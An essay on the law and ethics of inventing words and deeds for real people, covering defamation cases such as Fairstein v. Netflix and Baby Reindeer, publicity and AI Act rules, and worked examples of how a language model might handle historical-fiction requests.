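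Castel distinguished between words and deeds. He reasoned that the average viewer would know the dialogue wasn't verbatim but would expect it to capture the essence of what people had said and done. One surviving claim concerned a suggestion that Fairstein had hidden DNA evidence, which she denies. In 2023 he refused to end the case before trial. He wrote that dramatists may present their own version of events "provided that the account has some support in the historical record". SDNY Blog quotes both passages. They suggest that a model writing a docudrama about living people can invent wording fairly safely, but can't safely invent a crime. Such a rule does little to protect the factual record, because people copy the invented wording.

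The placement of the disclaimer also counted against Netflix. Castel contrasted the disclaimer in the credits with the more prominent one Netflix used for *The Crown*, according to an article by Nesenoff & Miltenberg (2023), the firm that represented Fairstein. The parties settled in June 2024, shortly before trial. Fortune's *Netflix settles defamation case with former Manhattan prosecutor over 'racist, villainous' portrayal* (2024) reports that Fairstein received no money and that Netflix agreed to give $1 million to the Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people. BET's *Netflix and Ava DuVernay Settle Defamation Lawsuit Over 'When They See Us'*, citing the BBC, adds that Netflix agreed to move the disclaimer from the credits to the beginning of each episode.

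Fairstein said the case was about setting the historical record straight, but the disclaimer does little to correct it. A viewer who reads that "certain characters, incidents, locations, dialogue, and names" are fictionalized learns nothing about the DNA evidence. General labels of this kind failed in experiments on readers and viewers, though the disclaimer may well help Netflix in court.

### "This is a true story"

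Netflix's *Baby Reindeer* (2024) shows what can happen when a partly invented story is labeled as true. The comedian Richard Gadd based the series on his own experience of being stalked and named the stalker Martha. Viewers soon identified a Scottish woman, Fiona Harvey, partly because, as Bird & Bird note, the series included a tweet identical to one of hers. In the series, Martha goes to prison for stalking. Harvey, who reportedly has no such conviction, sued.

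*Baby Reindeer* opened with the words "This is a true story", although each of its seven episodes ended with a disclaimer that Gadd had fictionalized some characters, incidents and dialogue. According to The Advocate, Judge R. Gary Klausner observed that Gadd had worried about the opening line and Netflix had insisted on it. Gadd's stage play was billed only as "based on a true story". MLRC's *Defamation Lawsuit against Baby Reindeer Survives Motion to Dismiss* (2025), from an association of media lawyers, explains that the opening card outweighed the closing disclaimer. According to KVIA (2024), Klausner thought Harvey might be able to show actual malice if Netflix had knowingly presented fictionalized events as fact. He dismissed her negligence and right of publicity claims.

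The case is still undecided. Netflix appealed, and the court paused the case that October at both sides' request, according to a docket entry on PacerMonitor (2024). A year later, the federal appeals court for the western states ruled in a different case that defendants can't immediately appeal this kind of decision (Turner, Laidman and colleagues, 2025). That ruling is probably why the appeals court has now found that it lacks jurisdiction over Netflix's appeal, which The A.V. Club's *Netflix still trying, failing to make its Baby Reindeer lawsuit go away* reported in October 2026. The case reopened in November with a longer complaint, according to Patton (2026), in *'Baby Reindeer' Defamation Suit Reopens After Martha Inspiration Amends Complaint*. Harvey wants more than $150 million, and C21Media's *US judge sets May trial date for $150m Baby Reindeer defamation case* reports that a jury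 trial is set for May 2027.

A model can make the same mistake in a single sentence. If a user asks for a scene about a living person and the model introduces it as "what really happened that night", the introduction undercuts any signal from the word "scene" that the account is fiction. Describing the dialogue as invented but "true to events" is also a mistake unless the events are in the sources.

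*The Lost King* (2022) dramatizes the search that found Richard III's skeleton under a Leicester car park. Richard Taylor, a university administrator at the time, appears in it under his own name as an obstacle to the amateur historian Philippa Langley. He sued in England. According to Bird & Bird, the judge decided at a preliminary hearing in 2024 that the film made two defamatory statements about him. One was a factual claim that he had knowingly misrepresented the project and played down Langley's part in it. The other was an opinion that he had been smug and patronizing towards her. The judge gave more weight to the film's overall impression than to its transcript, because people watch a film once and respond to tone of voice. A film can therefore defame someone even if its script contains nothing very damaging.

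The case settled in October 2025. The filmmakers agreed to pay Taylor's costs and substantial damages, and to add a statement at the start of the film that his portrayal was fictional and that he had acted with integrity. This statement is much more specific than the label Fairstein obtained. It names Taylor and corrects the film's impression of him before viewers meet the character. It also protects the factual record to some extent, though Taylor could obtain it only because he was alive.

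### The dead can't sue

In the United States and England, a false statement about a dead person gives neither the estate nor the family a claim for defamation. Shakespeare's Richard III, which has been staged for more than four centuries, shows the king having his nephews killed, and the real Richard's admirers can't sue for defamation. In England, unlike in many American states, a defamation claim also ends if the person was alive at publication but dies before judgment.

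Lawyers usually justify barring defamation suits on behalf of the dead by treating reputation as personal. A dead person can't lose a job, suffer humiliation, or testify about what happened. The rule also has a practical purpose. If descendants could sue, historians would have to defend every harsh judgment of a king or general against relatives who had never met him. The rule therefore protects both honest research and invention about the dead.

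But a story about the dead can still defame the living. In the earlier example, a user asks for a scene in which Nixon tells his family he will resign. Nixon died in 1994, but his daughters outlived him. If the model had one of them burn a document that night to obstruct an investigation, the scene would accuse her of a crime, and Nixon's death would be no defense. The same applies to aides, doctors, secretaries and former spouses. An invented affair may damage the other person's reputation. The people at risk are often minor characters, whom neither the user nor the model treats as historical figures.

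MGM learned this from *Rasputin and the Empress* (1932), a film about the Russian mystic whom a group of noblemen murdered in 1916. In the film, Rasputin ravishes Princess Natasha, the fiancée of one of his killers. Natasha was invented, but Princess Irina, the wife of one of the real killers, Prince Felix Youssoupoff, sued in England, arguing that viewers would take Natasha for her. She won £25,000, and the Court of Appeal upheld the award in 1934. The film had opened by announcing that a few of its characters were still alive. Hollywood studios then adopted the familiar notice that any resemblance to real persons is coincidental, which makes little sense on a film that uses people's real names.

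### The German exception

Germany gives the dead some protection. Klaus Mann's novel *Mephisto* (1936) is about Hendrik Höfgen, an actor who advances his career by serving the Nazis. Readers easily recognized Höfgen as Gustaf Gründgens, a famous actor who had been married to Mann's sister. Gründgens died in 1963, and his adopted son sued to stop a West German publisher from issuing the book.

The publisher had printed Mann's statement that all the characters were types, not portraits. During the litigation, a Hamburg court ordered a longer foreword explaining that Mann had written the book in exile and that his imagination had shaped the characters. The same court later decided that the foreword wasn't enough and banned publication. In 1971 the Federal Constitutional Court split three to three, which left the ban in place. It held that the state's duty to protect human dignity doesn't end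 at death, and that a novelist's artistic freedom has to be weighed against that duty.

The protection weakens as memory of the person fades, and so does the interest in preventing a false picture of his life. That second interest is unusual, since an English or American judge asks only whether someone has suffered harm. The German courts valued the accuracy of a dead man's portrait, at least for a time, but didn't set a number of years. Gründgens had been dead for just over seven when they ruled, and the protection is unlikely to restrict what a model writes about Napoleon. Another publisher issued *Mephisto* in 1981, and it became a bestseller.

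The ruling still protects the record poorly. It concerns serious distortions of a person's life, so it wouldn't cover a harmless invented maxim or Marie Curie's complaint about the trains. It could also suppress true or arguable claims. Gründgens did run the Prussian State Theatre under Hermann Göring's patronage, and Mann's unflattering novel was partly a warning about men who had made that choice.

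Germany protects some historical facts directly. Its criminal code makes it a crime to deny the Holocaust publicly in a way that is likely to disturb the peace, with exceptions that include art, research and teaching. A play can therefore have a Nazi character deny the Holocaust, but the exception may not cover someone who posts the speech on its own as an argument.

### Faces and voices after death

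The dead have more legal protection against imitation of their faces and voices than against words invented for them. Much of this protection comes from the American right of publicity, which lets people control the commercial use of their name or likeness and passes to their heirs in many states.

California's version for the dead, section 3344.1 of its Civil Code, lasts seventy years after death. It originally covered products and advertising, such as a dead actor's face on a T-shirt, and excluded plays, books, films and similar works. Since January 2025 it has also covered digital replicas in films, videos and sound recordings. Anyone who makes or distributes one without the consent of whoever holds the rights can owe at least $10,000. The new part has exclusions of its own:

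- news, public affairs and sports broadcasts
- comment, criticism, scholarship, satire and parody
- documentary, historical and biographical portrayals, even somewhat fictionalized ones
- fleeting or incidental uses
- advertisements for any of these

The historical exclusion does not apply if the maker intends to create, and does create, the false impression that the work is an authentic recording in which the person took part. A docudrama can therefore include a digital Nixon who says invented things, but a fake newsreel of Nixon saying them is riskier. This part of the statute comes close to addressing the worry about false archive footage, but only rights holders can enforce it, and many of the clips that prompted the King estate's complaint to OpenAI might have qualified as satire.

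The limits exclude most historical figures. The person's name, voice or likeness must have had commercial value at death or because of the death, so an obscure victim of a crime may not be protected. Protection lasts seventy years after death. That period ended in 2025 for Einstein, who died in April 1955, and Napoleon and Curie died too long ago to be covered. A digital replica must realistically imitate a voice or visual likeness, so an invented letter doesn't count, however well the model imitates the person's style.

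Other states' laws differ. New York's 2021 law covered digital replicas of dead performers in scripted works and musical performances for forty years after death. In its original form, a maker could avoid liability with a conspicuous notice in the credits that the use was unauthorized, but this notice did not address whether the portrayal was accurate. In December 2025, New York gave heirs' consent a larger role. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, added voices to the state's existing protection for names and likenesses, which also continues after death.

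Consent can work against accuracy. An estate may license a digital replica that says flattering things the person never said, and refuse one that reads out an embarrassing letter the person wrote. The flattering replica would be lawful in all of these states, while the one reading the letter might be unlawful unless an exclusion applied.

### The European disclosure duty

The EU's AI Act requires disclosure instead of consent. Under Article 50(4), which has applied since 2 August 2026, anyone who uses an AI system professionally to make a deepfake must disclose that the content is artificial. The Act defines a deepfake as an image, recording or video made or altered by AI that resembles existing people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. It does not distinguish between living and dead subjects.

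The duty is lighter for an "evidently artistic, creative, satirical, fictional or analogous work". The maker still has to disclose that the work contains such material, but can do so in a way that doesn't interfere with watching or enjoying it. A feature film with a synthetic Cromwell wouldn't need a caption throughout. A notice at the start or in the credits could be enough, depending on how regulators read "appropriate".

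The word "evidently" limits this concession. A talking Napoleon in a comedy is obviously fictional, but a sober imitation of a filmed lecture by Hannah Arendt may not be, in which case its maker would have to meet the ordinary disclosure duty. More convincing imitations therefore need more disclosure, which is sensible for protecting the factual record.

The Act is much less useful for text. Professional users who publish AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that it is AI-generated, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. This doesn't cover novels, which aren't meant to inform the public in this way, and a newspaper wouldn't have to disclose that a false quotation was AI-generated if an editor had checked it and the paper took responsibility for it. None of these duties apply to private individuals who post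 an imagined letter for fun.

A separate rule, Article 50(2), requires companies that provide AI systems to mark synthetic text, images and sound in a form that machines can detect. Legislators gave providers of systems already on the market a few extra months to comply. If the marks survived copying, a developer could use them to find invented letters in training data. But a mark shows only that text is AI-made, so an accurate encyclopedia entry drafted by a model would have the same mark as a fabricated diary, and the mark would not show which words are invented. The AI Act protects people from mistaking the origin of what they see, which only partly protects the factual record.

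### A right not to be credited with someone else's words

Britain's rule against false attribution fits the imagined letter better than any law on AI. The Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 gives a person the right not to have a literary work falsely attributed to them as its author. The right lasts until twenty years after death, and the estate can enforce it. Infringement doesn't require damage to anyone's reputation, so even a flattering forgery can qualify.

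Alan Clark, a Conservative politician known for his indiscreet published diaries, sued the *Evening Standard* for falsely attributing a column to him. The column was a spoof in which the journalist Peter Bradshaw imagined what Clark might be writing. It carried Clark's photograph and had his name in the headline, while an introduction named Bradshaw and explained the joke. In 1998 the High Court ruled for Clark because a substantial number of readers would see the headline and miss the explanation. The newspaper could have continued the parody if it had made the true authorship clear enough.

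A model that writes a diary for a living British politician could avoid false attribution with a title such as "An imaginary diary of", because the title is what misled Clark's readers. The right against false attribution probably wouldn't cover a single invented remark, because a remark is too short to count as a literary work. The right lasts for twenty years after death, and for Curie that period ended in 1954, decades before Parliament passed the 1988 Act. American law has no close equivalent for writers.

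### Who answers for a model's output

When a novelist defames someone, the novelist and the publisher are the obvious defendants. Liability is less clear when a model writes the fiction, because the user asks for the words, the developer's system composes them, and a business in between may have written the system's instructions. Courts have decided few cases about this, and the best-known ones concern false statements that a model presented as fact, not fiction that a user requested.

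In *Walters v. OpenAI*, Frederick Riehl, the editor of a website about guns, had asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit. It produced a false accusation that Mark Walters, a radio host with no part in the case, had embezzled money. Riehl checked, quickly realized that this was untrue and never published it. Walters sued OpenAI, and in May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for the company on several independent grounds:

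- Given the warnings that ChatGPT could be wrong, and what Riehl knew, a reasonable reader in his position wouldn't have taken the output as fact.
- Walters hadn't shown that OpenAI was negligent.
- He was a public figure and couldn't prove actual malice.
- He had suffered no damages that he could recover.

OpenAI's general warnings helped it in this case, but Riehl was an unusually careful reader who had access to the real lawsuit. The ruling also comes from a trial court and doesn't bind judges elsewhere. A person would have a stronger case if they lost a job because an employer believed ChatGPT.

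Germany's Hamburg Regional Court took a stricter view in September 2025, when it issued a preliminary injunction against Elon Musk's company xAI over a post by its chatbot, Grok. Grok had written on the social network X that the campaign group Campact received taxpayers' money, but Campact said it was funded by donations. The court treated the post as xAI's own statement. Grok had posted its claim publicly under its own account, whereas ChatGPT had answered one man in private, and that difference may matter as much as the difference between the two legal systems.

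Requested fiction should be easier for a developer to defend than either of these. If a user asks for a scene in which a living senator takes a bribe, the user knows that the bribe is invented, so the scene misleads nobody while only she sees it. If she posts it as a leaked transcript, she makes the false statement and is the natural defendant. A developer would be in a weaker position if its product published the scene automatically, or kept generating the same accusation after someone complained. A business that has a model play a living person, and hides the instruction that makes the conversation fictional, can't rely in the same way on the visitor knowing that the words are invented.

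Section 230, a federal law, also protects American websites from liability for what their users write. It may not protect a developer whose model writes the text itself, and *Walters* didn't settle that question.

These rules are poorly suited to the careless copying that explains so many false quotations. Suppose a playwright invents a confession for a living senator and labels it as fiction, and a reader later finds the line without the label and posts it in good faith. In the United States, the senator might well lose a suit against either of them, because the playwright didn't present the line as fact and the reader didn't know it was false or seriously doubt it. In England, the reader could be liable, because repeating a libel counts as publishing it and honest belief is not in itself a defence. If the line were attributed to Marie Curie instead, nobody would be liable in either country,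 because she is dead.

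## Working through actual requests

Suppose a model receives five requests. A novelist wants a scene in which Abraham Lincoln meets Frederick Douglass. An office manager wants ten stirring lines "by Churchill" for posters. A screenwriter wants a docudrama scene in which a living, named prosecutor hides evidence. A local historian wants a speculative biography of an enslaved woman who appears in only two documents. A teacher wants the model to answer students' questions as Albert Einstein. Only the prosecutor scene is likely to lead to a lawsuit, but the posters are the most likely to add false quotations to the factual record.

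| Request | Living person? | Can someone easily lift out a line? | Does it look like evidence? | Does it serve persuasion? | Is the record thin? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lincoln and Douglass | No | Sometimes | No | No | Only for parts of the meeting |
| Churchill posters | No | Yes, that is the purpose | Yes, it looks like a quotation | Yes | No |
| The prosecutor | Yes | The accusation travels more easily than the words | Somewhat, since viewers expect the gist to be true | Possibly | It depends on the case |
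| The enslaved woman | No | Yes | Yes, it looks like research | No | Extremely |
| Einstein in class | No | Yes, every answer has his name on it | Somewhat, like an interview | No | No, but it has no answer to most pupils' questions |

Nobody knows how often invented lines get repeated as real quotations, so it makes sense for a model to prefer measures that demand little of the user, and to use more demanding ones only when the likely harm is serious.

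### Lincoln meets Douglass

Douglass, a leading abolitionist who had escaped from slavery, first met Lincoln on 10 August 1863, when he went to ask for fair treatment of black soldiers. According to HistoryNet, he walked into the White House without an appointment, handed over his card and waited among white visitors. Two days later he reported on the visit to the officer who had suggested it, in *Frederick Douglass to George L. Stearns, August 12, 1863*. He quoted a few of Lincoln's remarks, but when he came to Lincoln's defence of his whole policy on slavery, he wrote only "I need not here repeat his views", so a novelist has to supply that defence.

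Defenders of free writing would have the model write the scene and hand it over. Those who favour marking would add a note. Among supporters of restriction, only someone who applied Anthropic's broad rule on public figures literally would refuse, since the narrower rule covers persuasive writing. Nearly everyone therefore agrees that the model should write the scene, and the dispute is about the note. The model could write something like this:

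> Lincoln's feet stuck out so far from the low chair that a secretary had to step over them. When he heard the name he got up, which took some time.
>
> "I know who you are, Mr. Douglass," he said. "Mr. Seward has told me all about you. Sit down."
>
> The only free chair had papers on it. Douglass picked them up, found nowhere to put them, and held them on his knees while he talked about pay. A white private drew thirteen dollars a month. A black one drew ten, less three for clothing.
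>
> "Three dollars," said Lincoln. "Is the coat any good?"
>
> "It comes apart at the shoulder, sir."
>
> Lincoln looked at his own sleeve. Then he began to talk, much faster than Douglass had expected. People called him slow. A senator had lately called him worse.
>
> "No man can say," he said, "that having once taken the position I have contradicted it or retreated from it."
>
> *Author's note: Lincoln's last sentence comes from a letter Douglass wrote two days after the meeting. He also wrote that he told Lincoln much the same as he had just told the secretary of war, which included a complaint about unequal pay. The low chair and the greeting come from a memoir he published eighteen years later. The pay figures are right, but I don't know that he quoted them. I made up the papers on his knees and everything about the coat.*

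The most quotable sentence in the scene is one that Douglass reported at the time. The invented lines are about a coat, and people are unlikely to repeat them elsewhere, for the same reason that nobody credits Aristotle with Laurence Peter's joke about coffee. Someone might still quote them as an example of Lincoln's humour, but the note would help anyone who found the original page.

The note also separates the two sources. The chair and the greeting come from *Life and Times of Frederick Douglass*, first published in 1881. *Frederick Douglass on Abraham Lincoln* (2013) reprints the passage from the 1892 edition. The greeting isn't in the letter. Douglass may have remembered it exactly after eighteen years, or he may have improved it. Calling both sources "documented" would hide that doubt.

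*AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (Wilkens, 2026) cites research showing that models reuse plot elements from one story to the next, while human plots rarely recur. If dialogue works the same way, a model could give two novelists who ask for this scene the same joke about the coat. A reader who found it in both novels could reasonably conclude that it came from a common source.

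### Do notes spoil the fiction?

The novelist may find the note annoying. She knows the dialogue is invented because she asked for it, so reminding her after every scene is patronizing. Putting the reminders inside the story also ruins it.

The note on the Lincoln scene is useful because it shows the writer which lines she can defend if a reader writes in, which she would otherwise have to look up herself. The complaint is fair when the note is "Remember that this is a work of fiction", which gives her no new information. Historical novelists often publish a note like the Lincoln one anyway, and because it is separate from the story, she can keep, rewrite or delete it without changing the scene.

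There is little evidence that such notes reduce enjoyment. In the experiment with stories by "Martin Rombouts", readers liked the stories equally whether they took them for fact or fiction, though they weren't shown any notes. The closest support for the objection comes from museum tests described in *Using a Large Language Model as Design Material* (2025). The tests used two simulated workers, Erik, who could answer anything, and Lars, who had restrictions and couldn't name his favourite food or say whether he had pets. Most participants preferred Erik, as did the two museum professionals, who had worried about disinformation before they tried the characters. But Lars was dull because he wouldn't invent details, not because his inventions were labelled, so the result is a better argument against refusing to write a scene than against adding a note to it.

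One note per chapter is enough, and the model should stop adding them if a novelist asks it to. A note in the chat is enough for her because she reads it and decides what to publish, and because a page of a novel doesn't look like a source.

If she asks for the same material as a letter from Lincoln to Douglass, the letter itself has to be marked as fiction. It should have a title such as "An imagined letter from Lincoln to Douglass" and no archive number. The same applies if she plans to paste the scene into a history website. Even if she doesn't need a note herself, her readers do, because they will never see the chat.

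### Ten lines for a poster

The office manager means no harm, and many false Churchill quotations like the one he wants already circulate. The International Churchill Society (2023) keeps a list of them, including "If you're going through hell, keep going", which it has seen on motivational posters. Lockheed Martin used another in a 2005 television advertisement. PolitiFact found a third in Florida governor Ron DeSantis's January 2024 post ending his presidential campaign.

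The argument for writing freely is weakest here. A novelist's readers know they are reading a novel, but people who walk past a poster see a sentence with a name under it, which is how a real quotation would be presented. The manager is responsible for what he hangs on the wall, but he has told the model what he plans to do, so the model can't treat the false attribution as a choice it couldn't have foreseen.

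Labeling the quote as invented doesn't work either, because no one would hang a poster with an honest label like "Churchill never said this". "In the style of Churchill" is more plausible, but it would be in small type and could be cropped out of a photograph. Refusing keeps the model's inventions out of the record but may send the manager to a quotation site, where he will find older fakes.

It would be better to give him ten lines of a different kind. Six could be real:

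| Line | Source |
|---|---|
| "Victory however long and hard the road may be." | House of Commons, 13 May 1940 |
| "We shall fight on the beaches, we shall fight on the landing grounds." | House of Commons, 4 June 1940 |
| "Let us therefore brace ourselves to our duty." | House of Commons, 18 June 1940 |
| "Humanity will not be cast down." | Speech in Dundee, 10 October 1908 |
| "Already behind the distant mountains is the promise of the sun." | The same speech |
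| "No one can guarantee success in war, but only deserve it." | *Their Finest Hour*, 1949 |

The other four could be new, with no name under them:

> Nobody else is coming, so let us do it well.
>
> Hold on until help arrives, then stay and help.
>
> Do the hard part first and tell us about it afterwards.
>
> We have been tired before and finished anyway.

The model has to take the real lines from a source and not from memory, because a fabricated quotation is worse when it has a date beside it. UK Parliament's *‘Blood, Toil, Tears and Sweat’* gives the volume and column of the official record for the speech of 13 May, and its *‘We shall fight on the beaches’* does the same for 4 June. Most people would misquote even the most famous line as "We shall fight them on the beaches", according to *‘We shall fight on the beaches’* (2013), on the British government's history blog. A model that can't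 search should offer fewer lines and tell the manager to check them.

The manager may be disappointed by the real quotations. In *Success*, Langworth sets real Churchill lines beside fake ones, and one reader commented that the real ones were "VASTLY more sober" and not much use as inspiration. The fakes are often simpler because someone has removed a qualification. For example, "Never, never, never quit" is a misquotation of a speech at Harrow School, in which Churchill made an exception for "convictions of honour and good sense".

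If the manager prefers something simpler, he can use the unattributed lines, though he should keep Churchill's photograph off those posters, or people will credit Churchill with the words. If he insists on putting Churchill's name under a new line, the model should decline that part of the request. But it can help a playwright who wants a new speech for Churchill, as it helped the novelist.

### The prosecutor who hides evidence

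The screenwriter's scene accuses a living woman of serious misconduct. Before writing the scene, the model should find out whether she did it, either by asking the screenwriter for a source or by looking for one.

If a court or an official inquiry found that the prosecutor withheld a laboratory report, the model can write the scene with invented dialogue, as long as she does nothing worse than the finding supports. If a defence lawyer has accused her and she denies it, the model can dramatize the accusation and the denial. If there is no source, it should offer an invented prosecutor in an invented case. Changing only her name isn't enough, because people who know the case would still recognize her, as readers recognized the psychologist in *Bindrim*.

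American law protects dramatists who invent a real person's words much more than those who invent a crime for that person, as Netflix found when Linda Fairstein sued. The law therefore only partly supports an argument for writing freely about real people.

A supporter of marking would put a disclaimer on the first page of the script. This might help the production company in court, but it may do less to protect the prosecutor, since the deepfake of Nancy Pelosi hurt her reputation for a time even though viewers found it hard to believe.

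The case for restriction is therefore strongest for this request, but the restriction only needs to cover the crime. The prosecutor can still lose her temper, eat a sandwich and say things nobody recorded. The model should also avoid hinting at the crime, for example by showing her lock her office door and then cutting to an empty folder.

An absurd sketch in which the prosecutor eats the evidence at a press conference is safer than a realistic scene in which she quietly shreds it. If she died a century ago, the legal risk mostly disappears, but an unsupported accusation of a crime still deserves a specific note.

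### A life from two documents

Suppose the local historian has a farm inventory that lists "Hannah, 24" among the property, and a newspaper notice offering a reward for her return. (Hannah and both documents are invented for this example.) Someone who favours free writing would let the model give her a childhood, a sweetheart and a voice. Someone who favours restriction could reply, correctly, that any invention would overwhelm the two documents. But if the model refuses, the only account of Hannah will still be the one her enslavers left.

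The evidence favours writing the biography with the marking inside nearly every sentence that goes beyond the documents. An author's note isn't enough, because a later reader who searches for Hannah may find one paragraph of the biography and nothing to compare it with. The model could write:

> The inventory lists four spinning wheels and no other woman of working age, so Hannah may have spent much of her day spinning. She ran away in March, according to the notice, but nobody recorded why.

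The first sentence gives a reason that readers can check and reject. The last leaves out a motive, where a model might have invented one. The biography should also print both documents in full at the beginning, so that readers can see how little evidence there is, and it shouldn't put any words of Hannah's in quotation marks.

The model has to be especially careful with comparisons. A sentence such as "Women on neighbouring farms often sold eggs at the Saturday market" sounds like research, and if no record supports it, the model has fabricated evidence while appearing to hedge. The model should base comparisons on local records that the historian supplies or that it can find, and name those records.

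A model may also write a stock character instead of a person. Wilkens describes an experiment with 101 simulated authors, modelled on real ones, in which the models flattened the differences within groups. Prompts that reduced the models' focus on race often led them to omit it altogether. A biography of Hannah could hedge every sentence with "may have" and still describe a stock character.

It isn't clear that this marking would teach a later model to doubt the guesses, because the training experiments didn't test conditional verbs.

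If the historian also wants a monologue in Hannah's voice, the model can write one as a separate piece, with a title such as "An imagined monologue for Hannah". Putting it in the biography as a chapter would make it look like testimony.

### Einstein takes questions from the class

Simulated historical figures seem to interest students, and there is some evidence that they help with learning. In *Living memories* (2023), Pataranutaporn, Danry and colleagues built a chatbot from Leonardo da Vinci's journal. People who read the journal and talked to the chatbot learned more, and were more motivated to learn about Leonardo, than people who only read the journal. This doesn't show that a chatbot can replace the source.

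The classroom studies are weaker. Santamaria-Velasco, Núñez-Naranjo and Morales-Urrutia (2025), in *Critical thinking and AI*, had 40 students talk to ChatGPT playing the South American independence leader Simón Bolívar. They reported significant progress in critical thinking, based on their analysis of the conversations. Shanghvi, Thakare and colleagues, in *Conversations for Learning*, let 52 pupils in an Indian school question five figures, including Gandhi and Einstein. Their published analysis follows only one pupil, who moved from factual questions to ethical and hypothetical ones, such as whether anyone could misuse the theory of relativity. Both studies looked at engagement and thinking, not at whether students later quote the chatbot as if it were the real person.

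The figures also don't sound much like their period. Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (*Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, 2025) gave GPT-4o passages from books published between 1905 and 1914 and told it to continue them in the same style. A program trained to estimate when prose was written dated most of the results to the twenty-first century, and giving GPT-4o twenty examples worked no better than giving it one. A small model trained only on books from 1880 to 1914 matched the period much more closely, though it was less coherent.

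The researchers then had models answer questions that period texts had answered. Experts first judged the models' answers one at a time. In a second test, other experts saw three models' answers beside the real passage and tried to pick out the real one.

| Text | Plausible for 1914 when read alone | Chosen as the real passage |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 48% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 64% | 10% |
| GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned on period passages | 80% | 30% |
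| Real prose from 1905–1914 | Not tested | 56% |

Prompting alone did not produce convincing answers, and fine-tuning only partly solved the problem. As many as a fifth of the answers included remarks, such as "in 1914, it is not yet known", that revealed they were imitations. But these slips do little to protect the factual record. Experts who read GPT-4o's answers without the real passages beside them accepted nearly two-thirds, and a pupil who finds one sentence under Einstein's name won't have the real passage for comparison either.

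*Chronologic* tests models with 866 questions based on English-language texts from 1831 to 1930. It reports clear progress in newer models, though no model tested was fully persuasive. It also found that reasoning models could usually see why their own poor answers were weak when shown better ones alongside them. A model could use this ability to check an answer against real period writing before giving it to a class.

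A model playing a character can apparently still distinguish true claims from false ones. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, had models play 15 historical characters, including Darwin, and used probes to see how the models represented claims believed at the time but now known to be false. Prompting made the larger model adopt the character every time but hardly changed what it represented as true. When the researchers trained that model on each character's worldview and self-descriptions, it defended the outdated claims 62% of the time when challenged. A school would therefore do better with a model prompted to play Einstein than with one trained deeply in the role, because the prompted model should more easily step out of character and correct itself.

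A model playing a historical figure needs permission to step out of character. In January 2025, the education company SchoolAI drew criticism for a chatbot simulating Anne Frank, the Jewish teenager whose diary describes hiding from the Nazis. Futurism reported that the historian Henrik Schönemann had found that the chatbot avoided assigning blame for her death. SchoolAI's *Strengthening ethical AI in classrooms* (2025) explains that the company had instructed its historical figures to keep replies short and stay in character. When someone asked who killed her, the chatbot answered that she had died of illness in a concentration camp, then changed the subject to building a better future.

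SchoolAI changed the instructions, and in its new example the chatbot names Bergen-Belsen and steps out of the role to add a bracketed note about the Nazi regime and the Holocaust. This is an improvement, but the note doesn't identify what the chatbot invented. The simulated Anne then says that, despite the tragedy, she believed in the goodness of people. The real Anne wrote something similar in her diary while in hiding, but the diary stops before her arrest, so it can't show what she believed in the camp. A pupil could easily copy the chatbot's sentence into an essay as her final view.

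If a teacher sets up a role-play with Einstein and tells the class it is a game, the free-writing view would have the model stay in character throughout. A supporter of restriction could limit Einstein to real quotations, but he would then have little to say. The evidence favours a role-play that the model interrupts when necessary. If a pupil asks about his violin, the model can answer as Einstein. If she asks whether he really said something, or wants a line for her essay, the model should answer as itself and give a source or admit that it has none. It should also answer as itself when asked about atrocities, because staying in character can leave out the most important fact.

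Pupils copy single answers, so a notice at the start of the session isn't enough. Each answer should appear under the name "Simulated Einstein", so that pupils can easily copy the label with it. The character can also admit ignorance without leaving the role. If a pupil asks what he ate on the day he finished a famous paper, he could reply that nobody wrote it down and that he was thinking about something else. This partly addresses the American Historical Association's concern that such chatbots make the past seem fully knowable.

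If the teacher mainly wants pupils to learn about the period, an invented person may work better than a famous one. *If These Walls Could Talk* (2026) describes a museum chatbot that played the hero of *Pelle the Conqueror*, a Danish novel about a poor worker in the nineteenth century. The paper suggests that if Pelle said he loved sushi, it would do less harm than the same mistake in the museum's own voice. The mistake also wouldn't attribute a false quotation to a real person. A teacher who needs Einstein himself can end the lesson by having each pupil choose the best answer the simulated Einstein gave and look for it in the real Einstein's published writings.
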